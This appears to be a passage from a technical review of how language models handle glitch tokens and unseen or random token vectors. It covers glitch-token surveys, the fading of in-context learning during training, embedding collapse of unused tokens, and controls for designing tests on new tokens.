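Models newer than GPT-3 still have glitch tokens. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", and it replied with a word that apparently means "people" in Malayalam. The model seems to have picked up roughly what the word means but could not copy it. This failure therefore looks different from failing on a random vector, which has no meaning to pick up.

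Finke found the word by studying the embeddings of GPT-oss, a model with public weights and the same tokenizer. About 936 tokens had very short vectors, but almost all of them were reserved tokens or bytes. Many of the strange tokens that ordinary text could contain, such as Chinese gambling slogans, had unusually long vectors, so a search for short vectors would have missed them. When Finke asked the GPT models to translate 50 of the Chinese tokens, the models recognised some and failed on many others, while Claude 4 answered correctly every time. Claude 4 presumably splits these phrases into different tokens. If so, the GPT models' failures come from their tokens rather than from the phrases themselves.

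In *GlitchMiner*, Wu and colleagues (2026) search for the tokens that make a model most uncertain about its next output, rather than relying on patterns in the vectors. They report better detection than earlier methods on ten models from five families. Uncertainty is also an imperfect guide, since a model can be confidently wrong, as ChatGPT seems to have been when it kept answering "distribute".

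The most extensive count so far is by Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*. They asked ten models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, to repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. The models failed at least one of these tasks on between 11.9 and 19.5 per cent of tokens. Spelling and counting have no structural solution, because a random vector does not determine any letters. Only the repetition task tests whether a model can copy any given token, and the models failed it on between 6.8 and 9.6 per cent of tokens.

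These rates are much higher than Land and Bartolo's, but the studies used different methods, so the gap doesn't mean that models have become worse. Tang and colleagues found 11,733 tokens that failed repetition in Llama 3.1 8B, about 9 per cent of the vocabulary. Land and Bartolo had confirmed 556 in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. Tang and colleagues counted any answer that was not an exact copy as a failure. Land and Bartolo tested only the most suspicious 2 per cent of tokens, and confirmed a token only if the model almost never produced it.

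Tang and colleagues also tried to repair the failures without changing the models, by replacing each glitch token in the input with a sequence of tokens that spell the same text and that the model handles better. On average, this repaired 82 per cent of the tokens that had failed repetition. The models could therefore copy most of these strings, but only when they received them as other tokens, as one would expect of a conditional strategy. The experiment does not show whether reading or writing the glitch token was the obstacle, because the replacement also means that the model no longer has to write it. The repair rate also depended on how the token was split. Tang and colleagues tried up to eight sequences for each token and kept the best. When they used the pieces from which the tokenizer had built the token, they repaired only about 40 per cent across their three tasks.

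### Reporting results by frequency

A single average hides how accuracy varies with token frequency, so a tester should report accuracy separately for several frequency bands. The tester should also choose the same number of tokens from each band, because sampling from ordinary text yields too few rare ones. At α = 1.5, a random sample of 10,000 one-slot items would contain only about four tokens from the rarest tenth of the vocabulary.

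A perfect score is stronger evidence when the test has more items. If a model answers n independent items correctly, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This limit is 53 per cent for four items and falls to 1 per cent at about 300. The 300 items should each test a different token, because repeated questions about a few tokens provide little evidence about the rest of the band.

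Each band also needs a count of how often its tokens occurred in the training text, because "bottom 10 per cent" may mean a handful of occurrences in one model and millions in another. If the training text is not public, Land and Bartolo's indicators can give a rough ordering of the tokens, although Finke's results show that vector length can mislead. Researchers who train their own model can add dummy tokens that never occur in the text, as in *MUTANT*, and use them as a reference for zero occurrences.

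If an item has two slots, it helps to include pairs of one rare and one common word, such as "stoat is happy". When both words are rare, as in "stoat is wry", a failure does not show which word caused it.

The final band should consist of untrained, freshly drawn random vectors. It should exclude vocabulary tokens that never occurred in training, because training may still have pushed their vectors together. If accuracy falls steadily as the training count falls, the model's procedure depends on how well it has learned each token. If accuracy stays high down to the rarest band and collapses only for random vectors, the model can handle its whole vocabulary but will probably fail on a token added later.

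## When to test: the rule can appear early and fade

A test score describes one checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights saved at one point in training. The same network can pass a test on new tokens at one checkpoint and fail it at a later one, even while its accuracy on familiar tokens is still rising. Researchers call it transience when an ability appears and is later lost. Anand and colleagues found that structural in-context learning was transient in every model they trained in the ordinary way and in the two kinds of released model whose checkpoints they tested. If a model fails the test at its final checkpoint, that result alone can't show whether it had a general rule earlier in training.

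### BERT models that lose the rule

The MultiBERTs are retrained copies of BERT, released with checkpoints from throughout training. Anand and colleagues used three of them, each started from a different random seed. At 24 checkpoints, from the untrained network to step 2,000,000, they trained a separate linear probe on each layer to tell nouns from adjectives in ordinary sentences. They then applied these probes to the English test sets of common words, rare words and random vectors, and averaged the results across the three models.

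The main results come from layer 7, where the probe did best on ordinary text. Its accuracy on random vectors rose sharply early in training and fell to chance by the end. A random vector contains no information about word class, so the early success must have come from the rest of the sentence. The peak was clearest in the middle layers. The earliest and latest layers stayed near chance throughout, so probing only the last layer would have missed the rule even when it was strongest.

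For real words, the gain from context (accuracy at layer 7 minus accuracy at layer 0, the embeddings) shrank during training and eventually became negligible for both common and rare words. It shrank faster for common words, and Anand and colleagues think this is because training updates their embeddings far more often.

A gain near zero doesn't prove that a model has stopped using context, because layer 7 can't improve on embeddings that already give the right answer. The switch sets avoid this problem because memory and context give opposite answers on them. On these sets, too, the models moved from classifying a word by its position to classifying it by its identity. This shift was much slower than the loss of accuracy on random vectors, so for a long stretch of training the models still used context for words they had been trained on but could no longer use it for new ones.

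The probe may be a weak point because it is trained on ordinary words, so at late checkpoints it may pick up information that comes from their embeddings. If the network still computed the class of a random vector but stored it in a different form, the probe would miss it. Tests that use the model's own answers don't have this problem.

### Models that write from left to right

Anand and colleagues ran one such test on Pythia-1.4B, a language model with public checkpoints. They gave it the syllogism described earlier, in which the correct conclusion is that all X are Z. They tested the untrained model and then every 5,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 141,000, averaging three trials. Accuracy climbed to nearly perfect when X, Y and Z were all letters, but when X was an unseen token, it spiked early and then fell below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Something other than guessing must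 therefore have influenced the late answers.

The fall is better evidence than the spike, because a model early in training could score well just by repeating the most recent letter. The fall shows that by the end of training the model could not complete the sentence for an unfamiliar X, although it completed the same sentence almost perfectly for a familiar one.

The label task separates the two kinds of learning most clearly. Anand and colleagues trained a four-layer GPT-2-type network on it and tested whether the network could read newly assigned labels from the prompt. The network kept this ability for tokens from training, but for random vectors it gained the ability and then abruptly lost it.

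They repeated the experiment with uniform token frequencies and with skews from about 1 to 3. They also varied the label ambiguity from 5 to 20 per cent and changed the share of "bursty" prompts, in which the queried token appears several times among the examples. The model lost the ability to handle random vectors each time. In some runs with high skew and high ambiguity, its score on random vectors fluctuated after the first drop.

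### How trained embeddings can displace the rule

Anand and colleagues propose that the rule fades because training changes the embeddings. All embeddings are random at first, so whatever the layers learn in the first steps must work on vectors that are still close to random, and should also work on a newly drawn one. The embeddings then gradually move. In the small grammar model, nouns and adjectives end up in separate clusters, far from where they started. The later layers adapt to these clusters and can read a word's class directly from its embedding. Once the trained tokens have left the original region, training no longer penalises the layers for failing there. By then, a random vector is unlike the inputs the network has adapted to.

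The timing fits this explanation, because the grammar model's accuracy on random vectors disappeared just as a linear probe on the embeddings began to separate nouns from adjectives better than chance. This alone doesn't show that one change caused the other, but the rule also survived when Anand and colleagues kept resetting the embeddings during training, which supports a causal link. It is still unclear whether the rule faded because the later layers came to need the stored word class or because attention could no longer match and copy vectors from outside the trained region.

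Yao and Hang (2026), in *Context Staircase*, offer a reason why word class might enter the embeddings so early. They found that in networks that start with small weights, embeddings first encode the simplest statistical relation, between a token and its label regardless of context, and later encode relations that involve more and more of the surrounding tokens. A word's usual class is one of these simplest relations. Their result concerns the embeddings of tokens that occur in training, so it supports the first half of the explanation but not the claim that the later layers then fail on new vectors.

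Other grammatical information also moves towards the embeddings. Early in the MultiBERTs' training, probes read it best from later layers, which have had more opportunity to use context. As training continued, earlier layers came to hold it too. Anand and colleagues call this the "Pushdown Phenomenon". It happened first for names of people and places, then roughly in this order:

- the beginnings of phrases
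- parts of speech
- the ends of phrases
- grammatical links between words
- a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree, and distances within that tree

The links, depths and distances never fully moved into the embeddings, because they depend on the other words in the sentence. A model might therefore keep a general rule for such properties longer than for parts of speech. This is a guess, because Anand and colleagues ran the random-vector test on the MultiBERTs only for parts of speech.

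### In-context learning on known items can fade too

Chan and colleagues showed in 2022 which kinds of training data lead to in-context learning. A year later, Singh, Chan and colleagues trained similar networks for longer and found that the ability could peak and then slowly decline, as the networks began relying on memorised labels instead. They could prevent this decline with L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights. Anand and colleagues found that L2 regularisation does not preserve the ability to handle random vectors, so the two kinds of fading need at least partly different explanations.

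In 2025, Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning in a two-layer network trained on labelled characters gave way to the mixed strategy described earlier, in which the network copies a label that it recognises from memory. They call this strategy context-constrained in-weights learning. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, while the balance shifted towards memory.

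The strategies share their second layer, which finds a label in the prompt and copies it to the end, but their first layers differ. At the peak of in-context learning, the first layer links each label to the character before it, as in an induction head. Later, it attends from each label to the label itself, and the second layer looks for the label that the network has memorised for the queried character. When Singh and colleagues put the final second-layer weights into earlier checkpoints, the networks behaved much as before. When they froze the embeddings and first layer at some point in training, the networks' behaviour stopped changing.

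Because of the shared layer, the memory strategy both helps and displaces in-context learning. A new network learned very slowly from prompts with shuffled labels, where only context could help. It learned quickly when Singh and colleagues gave it the fixed second layer and output weights of a network that had finished training and relied on memory. But when they switched a network that had fully developed the memory strategy to data that allowed both strategies, in-context learning did not appear.

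They reproduced the rise and fall with a small mathematical model. Vectors a, b and c represent the parts of the in-context route, and d, b and c those of the memory route. Training minimises

L = (E₁ + μ) · E₂ + λ‖a ⊗ d‖²

where E₁ = ‖a\* ⊗ b\* ⊗ c\* − a ⊗ b ⊗ c‖² is the error of the in-context route, E₂ is the same expression with d in place of a, and the starred vectors are the targets. The symbol ⊗ stands for a product that is right only when all its parts are right. The last term makes it costly to keep both a and d. Since μ is positive, only a perfect memory route can bring the loss to zero, but d has eight times as many entries as a and takes longer to learn. The in-context route therefore forms first and later disappears. If μ is zero, both routes are equally good in the end, and the faster in-context route stays.

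This suggested a way to make in-context learning last. In the original data, the query and its match in the prompt were usually different drawings of the same character, which put the in-context route at a disadvantage. When Singh and colleagues used the identical drawing for both, in-context learning persisted, and it also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer network.

The label task with tokens already meets this condition, because a token has the same embedding wherever it appears. This may be why the network that Anand and colleagues trained could still read labels for known tokens. It lost this ability for random vectors, so data that preserves conditional in-context learning does not necessarily preserve structural in-context learning.

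### Why a general solution comes first, and how long it lasts

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses a trade-off between error and complexity to explain why networks learn a general rule at all, when memorising the training data usually gives a lower error. In one of the paper's tasks, a transformer sees balls drawn from one of D urns and has to predict the next ball. It can memorise the urns and identify which one the balls came from, or it can estimate the urn's proportions from the draws alone. The second solution is the general one, and it is simpler because it doesn't need to store the urns.

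They describe the network's prediction as a weighted average of the two. The log odds in favour of memory after N training steps are

η = γN^(1−a) · ΔL − ΔK

where ΔL is the advantage of memory in training error, ΔK is its extra complexity, and γ and a are constants fitted to the data. At first, the complexity term dominates and the general solution wins. Evidence for the memorising solution accumulates with training, and the balance tips at N\* = (ΔK / γΔL)^(1/(1−a)). If a were 0.5, doubling ΔK would make the general solution last four times as long.

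With three fitted constants, the formula closely matched networks from 11 training runs on each of three kinds of task. However, the fit covers only predictions on sequences from known tasks, and Wurgaft and colleagues leave its extension to new tasks for later work. They also found that networks with wider layers memorised more.

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, show that the same sequence can occur without competing circuits. They study kernel machines, which combine fixed features and cannot develop new internal mechanisms. The task is to infer a vector β from examples of y = β · x plus noise, where β takes only a limited number of values during training. As the number of training examples grows, the kernel machine first predicts from the average β, then comes close to the general solution, and finally memorises the training values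 of β.

In this account, the general solution is a simplified version of the memorising one, and the learner passes through it on the way to memorising. Turnbull and Simon also substantially delayed memorisation in transformers by removing finer statistical detail from the training tasks while keeping the number of tasks the same. Their theory for kernel machines is based on the number of training examples rather than training steps, so it doesn't directly predict which checkpoint of a language model would be best.

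How long the general solution lasts depends heavily on how much there is to memorise. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from varying numbers of Markov chains, each a table of probabilities for which of ten symbols follows the current one. The general solution is to count which symbols have followed the current one in the prompt. With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks memorised the chains and never learned the general solution. With between about 94 and 7,000, they learned it and later lost it, and above 7,000 they seem to keep it.

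The upper limit is an extrapolation, because training error keeps falling slowly and a network might eventually memorise the chains. Gibson and colleagues found that the time until memorisation replaces the general solution grows as (7,000 − K)⁻², where K is the number of chains. By this formula, the general solution would last 36 times as long with 6,000 chains as with 1,000.

In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) found a similar pattern in transformers trained to sort points into classes. Transformers trained on 2 sets of class boundaries memorised them immediately. Those trained on 4, 8 or 16 sets learned to infer new boundaries from the prompt but gradually lost this ability, and those trained on 512 or 2,048 largely kept it.

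Network design also matters. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the familiar rise and gradual decline of in-context learning on handwritten characters. It also compares ordinary 12-layer networks with networks that reuse the same layers or gain layers during training, and both alternatives favoured learning from context.

A network can also memorise before it learns the rule, as in the pair-completion task of Musat and colleagues. There, the network needs only one component to memorise the usual pairs but three to copy from context. The task's rare tokens repeatedly receive new random vectors during training, so the network can never memorise them.

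These experiments differ in what was new to the network at test time.

| Study | What is new in the test |
|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Characters, with new labels |
| Singh, Chan and colleagues | Labels for known characters |
| Singh and colleagues | Labels for known characters |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | Urns or regression tasks; in a third task, item vectors of the same kind as in training |
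| Gibson and colleagues | Transition probabilities between ten known symbols |
| Turnbull and Simon | Values of β |
| Dragutinović and colleagues | Class boundaries; the points are new in every prompt, in training too |
| *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* | Characters, with new labels |
| Musat and colleagues | Vectors for rare tokens, as in training |
| Anand and colleagues | Random vectors or an unseen token in place of trained embeddings |

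Only Anand and colleagues tested tokens whose vectors lie outside the region that training had moved the embeddings into, so the direct evidence that models lose the ability to handle new tokens comes from their work alone. The other experiments make it plausible that a general rule would fade and help explain why.

### How ambiguity and skew affect the strategy

Using context helps a network more when memory often gives the wrong answer. Anand and colleagues varied how often this happens in the grammar task by changing ε, the share of words that can be both nouns and adjectives. The table shows the strategy they observed and the lowest error rate possible using memory. The error rates come from the formulas given earlier, which are ε/2 if the model remembers only the class of the query and ε²/2 if it also looks up the other word.

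| Ambiguous words | Error with memory of the query | Error with memory of both words | Strategy for unambiguous words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.005% | Memory for almost all |
| 10% | 5% | 0.5% | Depends on how common the word is |
| 50% | 25% | 12.5% | Context for all |

The models lost the ability to handle random vectors even when half the words were ambiguous. Ambiguity forces a model to use the context, but the ambiguous words still have trained embeddings, so a model can classify them with a procedure that works only on familiar vectors.

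With a higher skew, the model relies more on memory for common words and more on context for rare ones. When all words were equally frequent, the models relied on context for known words more than they did under any skewed distribution. At a skew of 1.5, the models eventually lost conditional in-context learning as well, which would explain why they failed on rare words at that skew.

Burstiness favours in-context learning over memorisation. Musat and colleagues derive that if the relevant pair appears b times in a long prompt, the training signal for the in-context route is about b times as strong. This can help a model learn a rule faster, but in the label task, accuracy on random vectors still fell even when the training data was fully bursty.

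The grammar models lost the rule at all three vocabulary sizes, although having more to memorise helps in the other experiments. One likely reason is that each new token adds a row to the embedding table, where the model can store that token's class, whereas the networks that Gibson and colleagues trained had to fit every additional chain into the same number of weights.

### Choosing checkpoints

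A model's ordinary accuracy can be near-perfect whether or not it has a general rule. To find out whether it ever had one, a tester should run the random-vector test throughout training, and most frequently near the start. The MultiBERT checkpoints are 20,000 steps apart even early in training, so they cannot show exactly when the peak occurred and could miss a shorter one.

Results from a single training run can also be misleading. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks that differed only in their random seed, using about 94 chains. Some learned the general solution early, while others had not learned it after 50,000 steps.

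Testing should continue after a score drops, because an ability can return. When Singh and colleagues added feed-forward layers to their network and used fewer drawings of each character, in-context learning disappeared and later came back. A model in use should be tested at the checkpoint people run, and tested again after any further training.

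## Ruling out other reasons for failure on new tokens

A score on random vectors shows whether a model can do a task with new tokens, but not what goes wrong when it can't. At least four things can produce the same low score:

- The model has no rule. It does the task from memory, and its memory holds nothing about a new token.
- The model has a rule that works only in the learned region, the part of the embedding space where training has put the embeddings.
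- The model cannot output the new token. It may work out which token the answer needs and still give that token almost no probability.
- The model cannot tell several new tokens apart, because their vectors are almost the same.

A model lacks structural in-context learning if it has no rule or if its rule works only in the learned region. But a model that fails only because it can't output a token or tell two tokens apart may still process the prompt in a fully general way, and a test that avoids these problems could show this.

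Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues showed in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) that reading a new symbol and writing one are separate problems. One of their tasks is a short program that sets one variable to 1 and another to −1, then prints one of them. The test programs use variable names that never occurred in training. The answer is a number, and for tasks of this kind they proved that a wide enough one-layer transformer generalises to new names if the training data is large and varied enough. The proof assumes that training changes only the last layer.

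A transformer can fail even to copy the symbol it has just received if that symbol is new. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved this for the early training of an attention-only network with tied input and output embeddings of very high dimension. Each training example adjusts the copying weights only along the direction of its own token. A new token's vector is almost at right angles to all these directions, so the network learns to copy A, B and C without learning to copy D. It is hard to classify this failure as either lacking a rule or being unable to output a token, because the network has learned to copy particular tokens rather than a general rule for copying.

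### A task that exposes the reasoning

In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues used a task in which the tester can read where a model goes wrong. Each problem gives some rules, such as "If A and B then C", some facts and a query. The model has to write out its reasoning and then answer yes or no. The reasoning follows a procedure called forward chaining:

1. Start with the list of facts.
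2. Find a rule whose conditions are all on the list, and add its conclusion.
3. Repeat until the query is on the list or no rule adds anything new.

Suppose the rules are "If A and B then C" and "If B then A", the only fact is B, and the query is C. The model should add A, then C, and answer yes.

The symbols are single tokens, drawn at random for each problem from a set of 150, 600, 2,400 or 9,600. Each problem has 5 to 20 symbols and up to 40 rules. Since the symbols have new roles in every problem, the model cannot benefit from memorising what a symbol usually does. Unlike in the grammar task, success on familiar symbols therefore shows that the model has a rule for them.

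Lazić and colleagues trained a ten-layer network with tied tables on freshly generated problems for 50,000 steps. Its vocabulary contained 100 tokens that never appeared in training. They tested it on 2,048 problems in three conditions: familiar symbols only, an unseen token as the query, and unseen tokens for all the symbols. The standard network did well with familiar symbols and failed in the other two conditions.

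The model's written reasoning shows how it failed. In one problem, the rules included "If enchanting then U", where U stands for the unseen token, and "If perfect then silly". The only fact was "enchanting" and the query was U, so the correct answer was yes after one step. The model miscopied the first rule as "If enchanting then perfect", and later as "If enchanting then ugliest", and added both wrong conclusions to its facts. It then correctly applied "If perfect then silly", found nothing more to add and answered no. In another problem, the unseen token was among the facts, but the model left it out when copying them and again answered no.

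The model seems to forward-chain correctly in the first of these examples. It chose rules whose conditions were met and added their conclusions to its list, but it wrote a familiar word wherever it should have written the new one. This is strong evidence that it could not output the new token, but weak evidence that it lacked a rule.

The score alone would have been misleading. Half of the queries are true, and most of the model's mistakes were answering no when the answer was yes. A model that always fails to write the query will answer no every time and be right about half the time, the same score as a model that guesses. A tester can tell the two apart by counting wrong yes answers and wrong no answers separately.

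Lazić and colleagues added a direct route for copying input embeddings to the output. The network could then handle an unseen query if it had trained on enough different symbols, but it still failed when all the symbols were unseen. They attribute this failure at least partly to the similarity of the unseen tokens' vectors. The failure disappeared when they kept all embeddings fixed at their random starting values.

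Fixed embeddings keep the unseen tokens distinct, but they also keep the familiar tokens in the region where the unseen ones lie. Either change could explain the improvement, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of similarity. One could separate the two by giving the ordinary trained network freshly drawn vectors, which are distinct but lie outside the learned region.

### Why unused tokens end up alike

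Lazić and colleagues found that the vectors of the 100 unused tokens had become nearly identical during training. They call this embedding collapse, and they prove a lemma about how it can happen. Let D(t) be the distance, after t training steps, between the output vectors of two tokens that are never the correct answer. Under plain gradient descent,

D(t + 1) ≤ (1 − ληₜ + ηₜr²pₜ) · D(t)

where

- ηₜ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step
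- λ is the strength of weight decay
- r is the greatest length that the model's final vector h can have
- pₜ is the highest probability the model gives to either token on any training example.

The distance shrinks whenever r²pₜ is smaller than λ. Weight decay multiplies both vectors by 1 − ληₜ, so it reduces the distance by the same factor. Prediction errors also push each vector away from h, in proportion to its token's probability, and the term ηₜr²pₜ limits how much these pushes can differ. Many models normalise h to a standard length, which keeps r bounded, and a well-trained model gives unused tokens almost no probability, so only the effect of weight decay remains.

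The lemma's bound is conservative. Training lowers the score of the more probable token more than that of the other, which brings the two scores closer together. With a small learning rate, the prediction errors therefore cannot increase the distance at all.

But the effect of weight decay is tiny in the paper's experiments. The learning rate was at most 0.0001 and the decay 0.001, so each step shrinks the distance by at most one part in ten million, or about 0.5 per cent over 50,000 steps. Weight decay also shortens both vectors without changing the angle between them, so on its own it can't make them point the same way.

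The figure of 0.5 per cent applies if the software multiplies the decay by the learning rate, as in the lemma. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) uses a version without this multiplication, in which a decay of 0.001 would shrink the distance to almost nothing in 50,000 steps, though the angle would stay the same.

Lazić and colleagues trained their networks with AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, which adapts the step size for each weight. Even without weight decay (λ = 0), the unseen tokens ended up much more similar to one another than the familiar ones were, especially when the network normalised its final vector. Stronger decay made this collapse worse.

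A shared drift could explain all of this, but this is an inference from how the optimiser works, and the experiments did not test it directly. The errors push every unused token's vector away from the same average h. AdamW divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent updates, which largely cancels differences in the strength of these pushes. The vectors of all unused tokens then move by about the same amount in the same direction, at least until the updates become too small for the optimiser to rescale. Each vector keeps its own random starting component and gains a shared one.

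*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) found a similar drift across the whole vocabulary. Under plain gradient descent, the updates to the output vectors add up to zero, so the average vector does not move. Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based, scales up the updates for rare tokens, which moves the average. In nine combinations of model size and amount of data, the average vector was 63 to 82 per cent as long as a typical embedding. When Adam was made to use the same scale for every token, this fell to 1 to 3 per cent. The paper did not measure unused tokens separately.

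We can estimate how much drift a given similarity would require. Suppose each unused vector has its own part of length a, at right angles to the others' own parts, and a shared part of length s at right angles to all of these. The cosine similarity of any two vectors is then

c = s² / (a² + s²)

For a similarity of 0.9, the shared part must be three times as long as each vector's own part. If a vector with 1,024 entries, as in the logic network, starts with length 1, a typical entry is about 0.03. Fewer than 1,000 steps of 0.0001 in a constant direction would add three times that amount to each entry. Real steps vary in direction, but the training run had 50,000 of them, so a drift of this size is plausible. Weight decay would add to the effect because it shrinks both parts, and the drift renews only the shared one.

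If the drift is the main cause, collapsed tokens are easier to tell apart than their similarity suggests. The shared part adds the same amount to each unused token's score, so it cancels when the model compares these tokens with one another, but it lowers all their scores relative to familiar tokens. Land and Bartolo interpret the shared direction as a constant that lets a model give strongly negative scores to tokens that are never correct. The drift may therefore be one reason models cannot output unseen tokens.

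The part of the vector that the tokens share is more of a problem when the tokens are inputs, because normalisation makes each token's own part smaller relative to the whole vector. At a similarity of 0.9, a token's own part still makes up √(1 − 0.9), or about 32 per cent, of the vector's length. One network that Lazić and colleagues trained could solve problems with unseen symbols whose vectors had a similarity of about 0.9, so high similarity doesn't prove that a model confuses the tokens.

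### Unused tokens in Gemma 3

Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models have tied tables and 99 tokens that the developers deliberately left unused. Lazić and colleagues compared the vectors of these tokens with those of 100 randomly chosen ordinary tokens. The table gives the average cosine similarity within each group for the instruction-tuned models, which were trained further to follow requests. The last column is calculated from the formula above, assuming that a shared drift produced the similarity.

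| Model | Entries per vector | Unused tokens | Ordinary tokens | Shared part relative to own part (s/a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1,152 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 1.88 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2,560 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3,840 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.56 |

The unused tokens are more alike than ordinary tokens in all four models, but only in the smallest is the part they share longer than the part specific to each token. In the larger models, similarity alone is unlikely to make the tokens indistinguishable. Instruction tuning does not seem to have caused this similarity, because the unused tokens were at least as similar before it, with values of 0.79, 0.43, 0.33 and 0.29.

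Lazić and colleagues also fine-tuned the 1B model on logic problems, using 80 symbols of one kind at a time. It reached about 90 per cent accuracy in under 500 steps with adjectives or letters as symbols, but needed about 5,000 with unused tokens. They suggest that collapse may be responsible, but unused tokens also differ from adjectives because their embeddings contain no learned information and training has pushed down their output scores. A run with fresh random vectors in the same rows would show how much of the delay comes from the similarity between embeddings.

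### Which causes fit the earlier results

The tests described so far differ in whether the model has to write a new token and in how many new tokens it has to distinguish. These differences limit which causes can explain each failure.

| Test | New tokens per item | Must the model write one? | Result after ordinary training | Causes that could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun and adjective probe on the MultiBERTs | 2, freshly drawn | No | Chance | No rule, or a rule only for the learned region |
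| Label task | 2, freshly drawn | No | Ability lost for new tokens but kept for known ones | A rule only for the learned region |
| Syllogism | 1 | No | Below chance | A wrong rule (see below) |
| Artificial grammar task | 2, freshly drawn | Yes | Zero | No rule, a rule only for the learned region, or inability to output the tokens |
| Logic task, query unseen | 1 | Yes | Failure, mostly wrong "no" answers | Inability to output the token |
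| Logic task, all symbols unseen | 5 to 20 | Yes | Failure | Inability to output the tokens or tell them apart, or a rule only for the learned region |

Difficulty with output cannot explain the MultiBERT result. The new tokens are also unlikely to be too similar, since Anand and colleagues drew their vectors at random for the test. The models failed on random vectors long before they stopped using word order for known words. In between, they must have had some procedure for reading the context, which most likely worked only for vectors in the learned region.

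The label task supports this explanation more directly, because the network's rule still worked for known tokens and failed only when the vectors came from elsewhere.

The grammar task is harder to interpret because the model has to write the new words. As with rare words at a high skew, a score of zero instead of about 50 per cent suggests that the model could not match or write the new words. This task requires copying symbols, although Lazić and colleagues write that Anand and colleagues did not consider such tasks.

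Embedding collapse cannot explain the failures on freshly drawn vectors, because those vectors were not in the embedding table during training. Lazić and colleagues argue that collapse explains why resetting embeddings helps. That may be true for their unused tokens, but the results of Anand and colleagues need another explanation, such as the distance between random vectors and the learned region.

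### Scores below chance

In the syllogism "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are …", Pythia-1.4B ended up below chance when X was unseen, favouring the wrong letter Y over Z. GPT-2 large, an older model with 774 million parameters, did even worse, scoring 2 per cent when X was unseen, compared with 93.3 per cent when X was a letter.

A model without any rule should score near 50 per cent, because nothing would make it prefer Y. A score of 2 per cent means the model nearly always prefers Y, which suggests that it follows a wrong rule. The obvious candidate is repeating whatever last came after X. This is an inference, because the score doesn't show how the model arrived at Y.

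Research on the same syllogism with ordinary letters makes it more likely. Kim, Valentino and Freitas, in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024), traced how GPT-2 medium reaches the right answer. They replaced internal vectors from one prompt with those from another and measured how the preference for Z over Y changed. Some attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, first copy Y, the wrong answer, from "All X are Y". Other heads detect that Y occurs in both premises. A head in a middle layer then corrects the error by lowering the score of Y, and later heads bring Z to the end of the prompt.

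The correction can fail with familiar letters too, leaving the copied Y in place. In the letter version, Pythia-160M scored 0 per cent and Pythia-1B 30 per cent, while Pythia-410M scored 99 per cent. A score below chance therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has trouble with new tokens, and a tester should always compare it with the score on familiar ones. Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 large scored high on letters, so replacing X must have caused their reversal.

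It is not clear why an unseen X would disable the correction, which depends mainly on the repetition of Y. When Kim, Valentino and Freitas replaced X with another letter, the model's preference for the right answer hardly changed on average. One of the heads that lower the score of Y also attends to X, so an unusual vector there might disturb that head, but this is a guess.

The preference for Y also suggests that the models can match a new token to its earlier occurrence. Both Y and Z follow "All … are" in the premises. To prefer Y because of the words before it, a model has to match the X in the conclusion to the X in the first premise. It may therefore have a copying rule that works for new tokens but no logical rule that does. Position could also partly explain the preference, since Y always comes from the first premise.

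A tester can check whether a model is copying by breaking the link between the premises, as in "All X are Y. All W are Z. Therefore, all X are …", which changes the right answer from Z to Y. A model that applies the logical rule should change its answer too, while a model that repeats what followed X will answer Y in both versions.

### Controls for a test on new tokens

Spelling new words with familiar tokens avoids untrained vectors but creates other difficulties. Lazić and colleagues trained networks on symbols of up to two, three, four or five letters, with each letter as a token. The networks handled new combinations of the lengths they had trained on but did worse on symbols one letter longer than any they had trained on, which they often cut short. Those trained on symbols of up to four or five letters also did worse on the longer symbols if another symbol in the problem began with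 the same letters. A test with invented words should therefore use words of ordinary length that don't begin with the same letters.

With single new tokens, the tester should first replace one position at a time and then all of them together. In the syllogism, the model has to output Z but not X, so if it fails only when Z is new, it probably has trouble outputting new tokens. If it succeeds with a new token in each position separately but fails with all three at once, it may be confusing the new tokens with one another. Replacing only Y can inflate the score, because Y is also the wrong answer that the tester compares with Z. A model that can't output new tokens will favour the familiar Z even if it hasn't applied the rule. To avoid this, the tester can add an unrelated premise such as "All W are V" and compare Z with the familiar letter V.

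The answers should be familiar tokens wherever the task allows it. In the grammar task, for example, the tester could train the model to reply with one familiar token for nouns and another for adjectives. If the model has to write a new token, the tester can compare only the scores it gives to the new tokens in the prompt. Any part that their output vectors share then cancels out. If the right new token scores highest among these but the model still writes a familiar word, the model has identified the answer but failed to output it.

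A tester can check whether a rule works only in the learned region by drawing one set of new vectors from the distribution used to initialise the embeddings, and another from a distribution with the same average and spread as the trained embeddings. If the model succeeds only with the second set, its rule depends on the region. But a vector in the second set may happen to resemble a noun or an adjective, and the model could use that resemblance instead of the context. Using every vector equally often as a noun and as an adjective removes this advantage, because a model that relies on the resemblance will be wrong in one of the roles.

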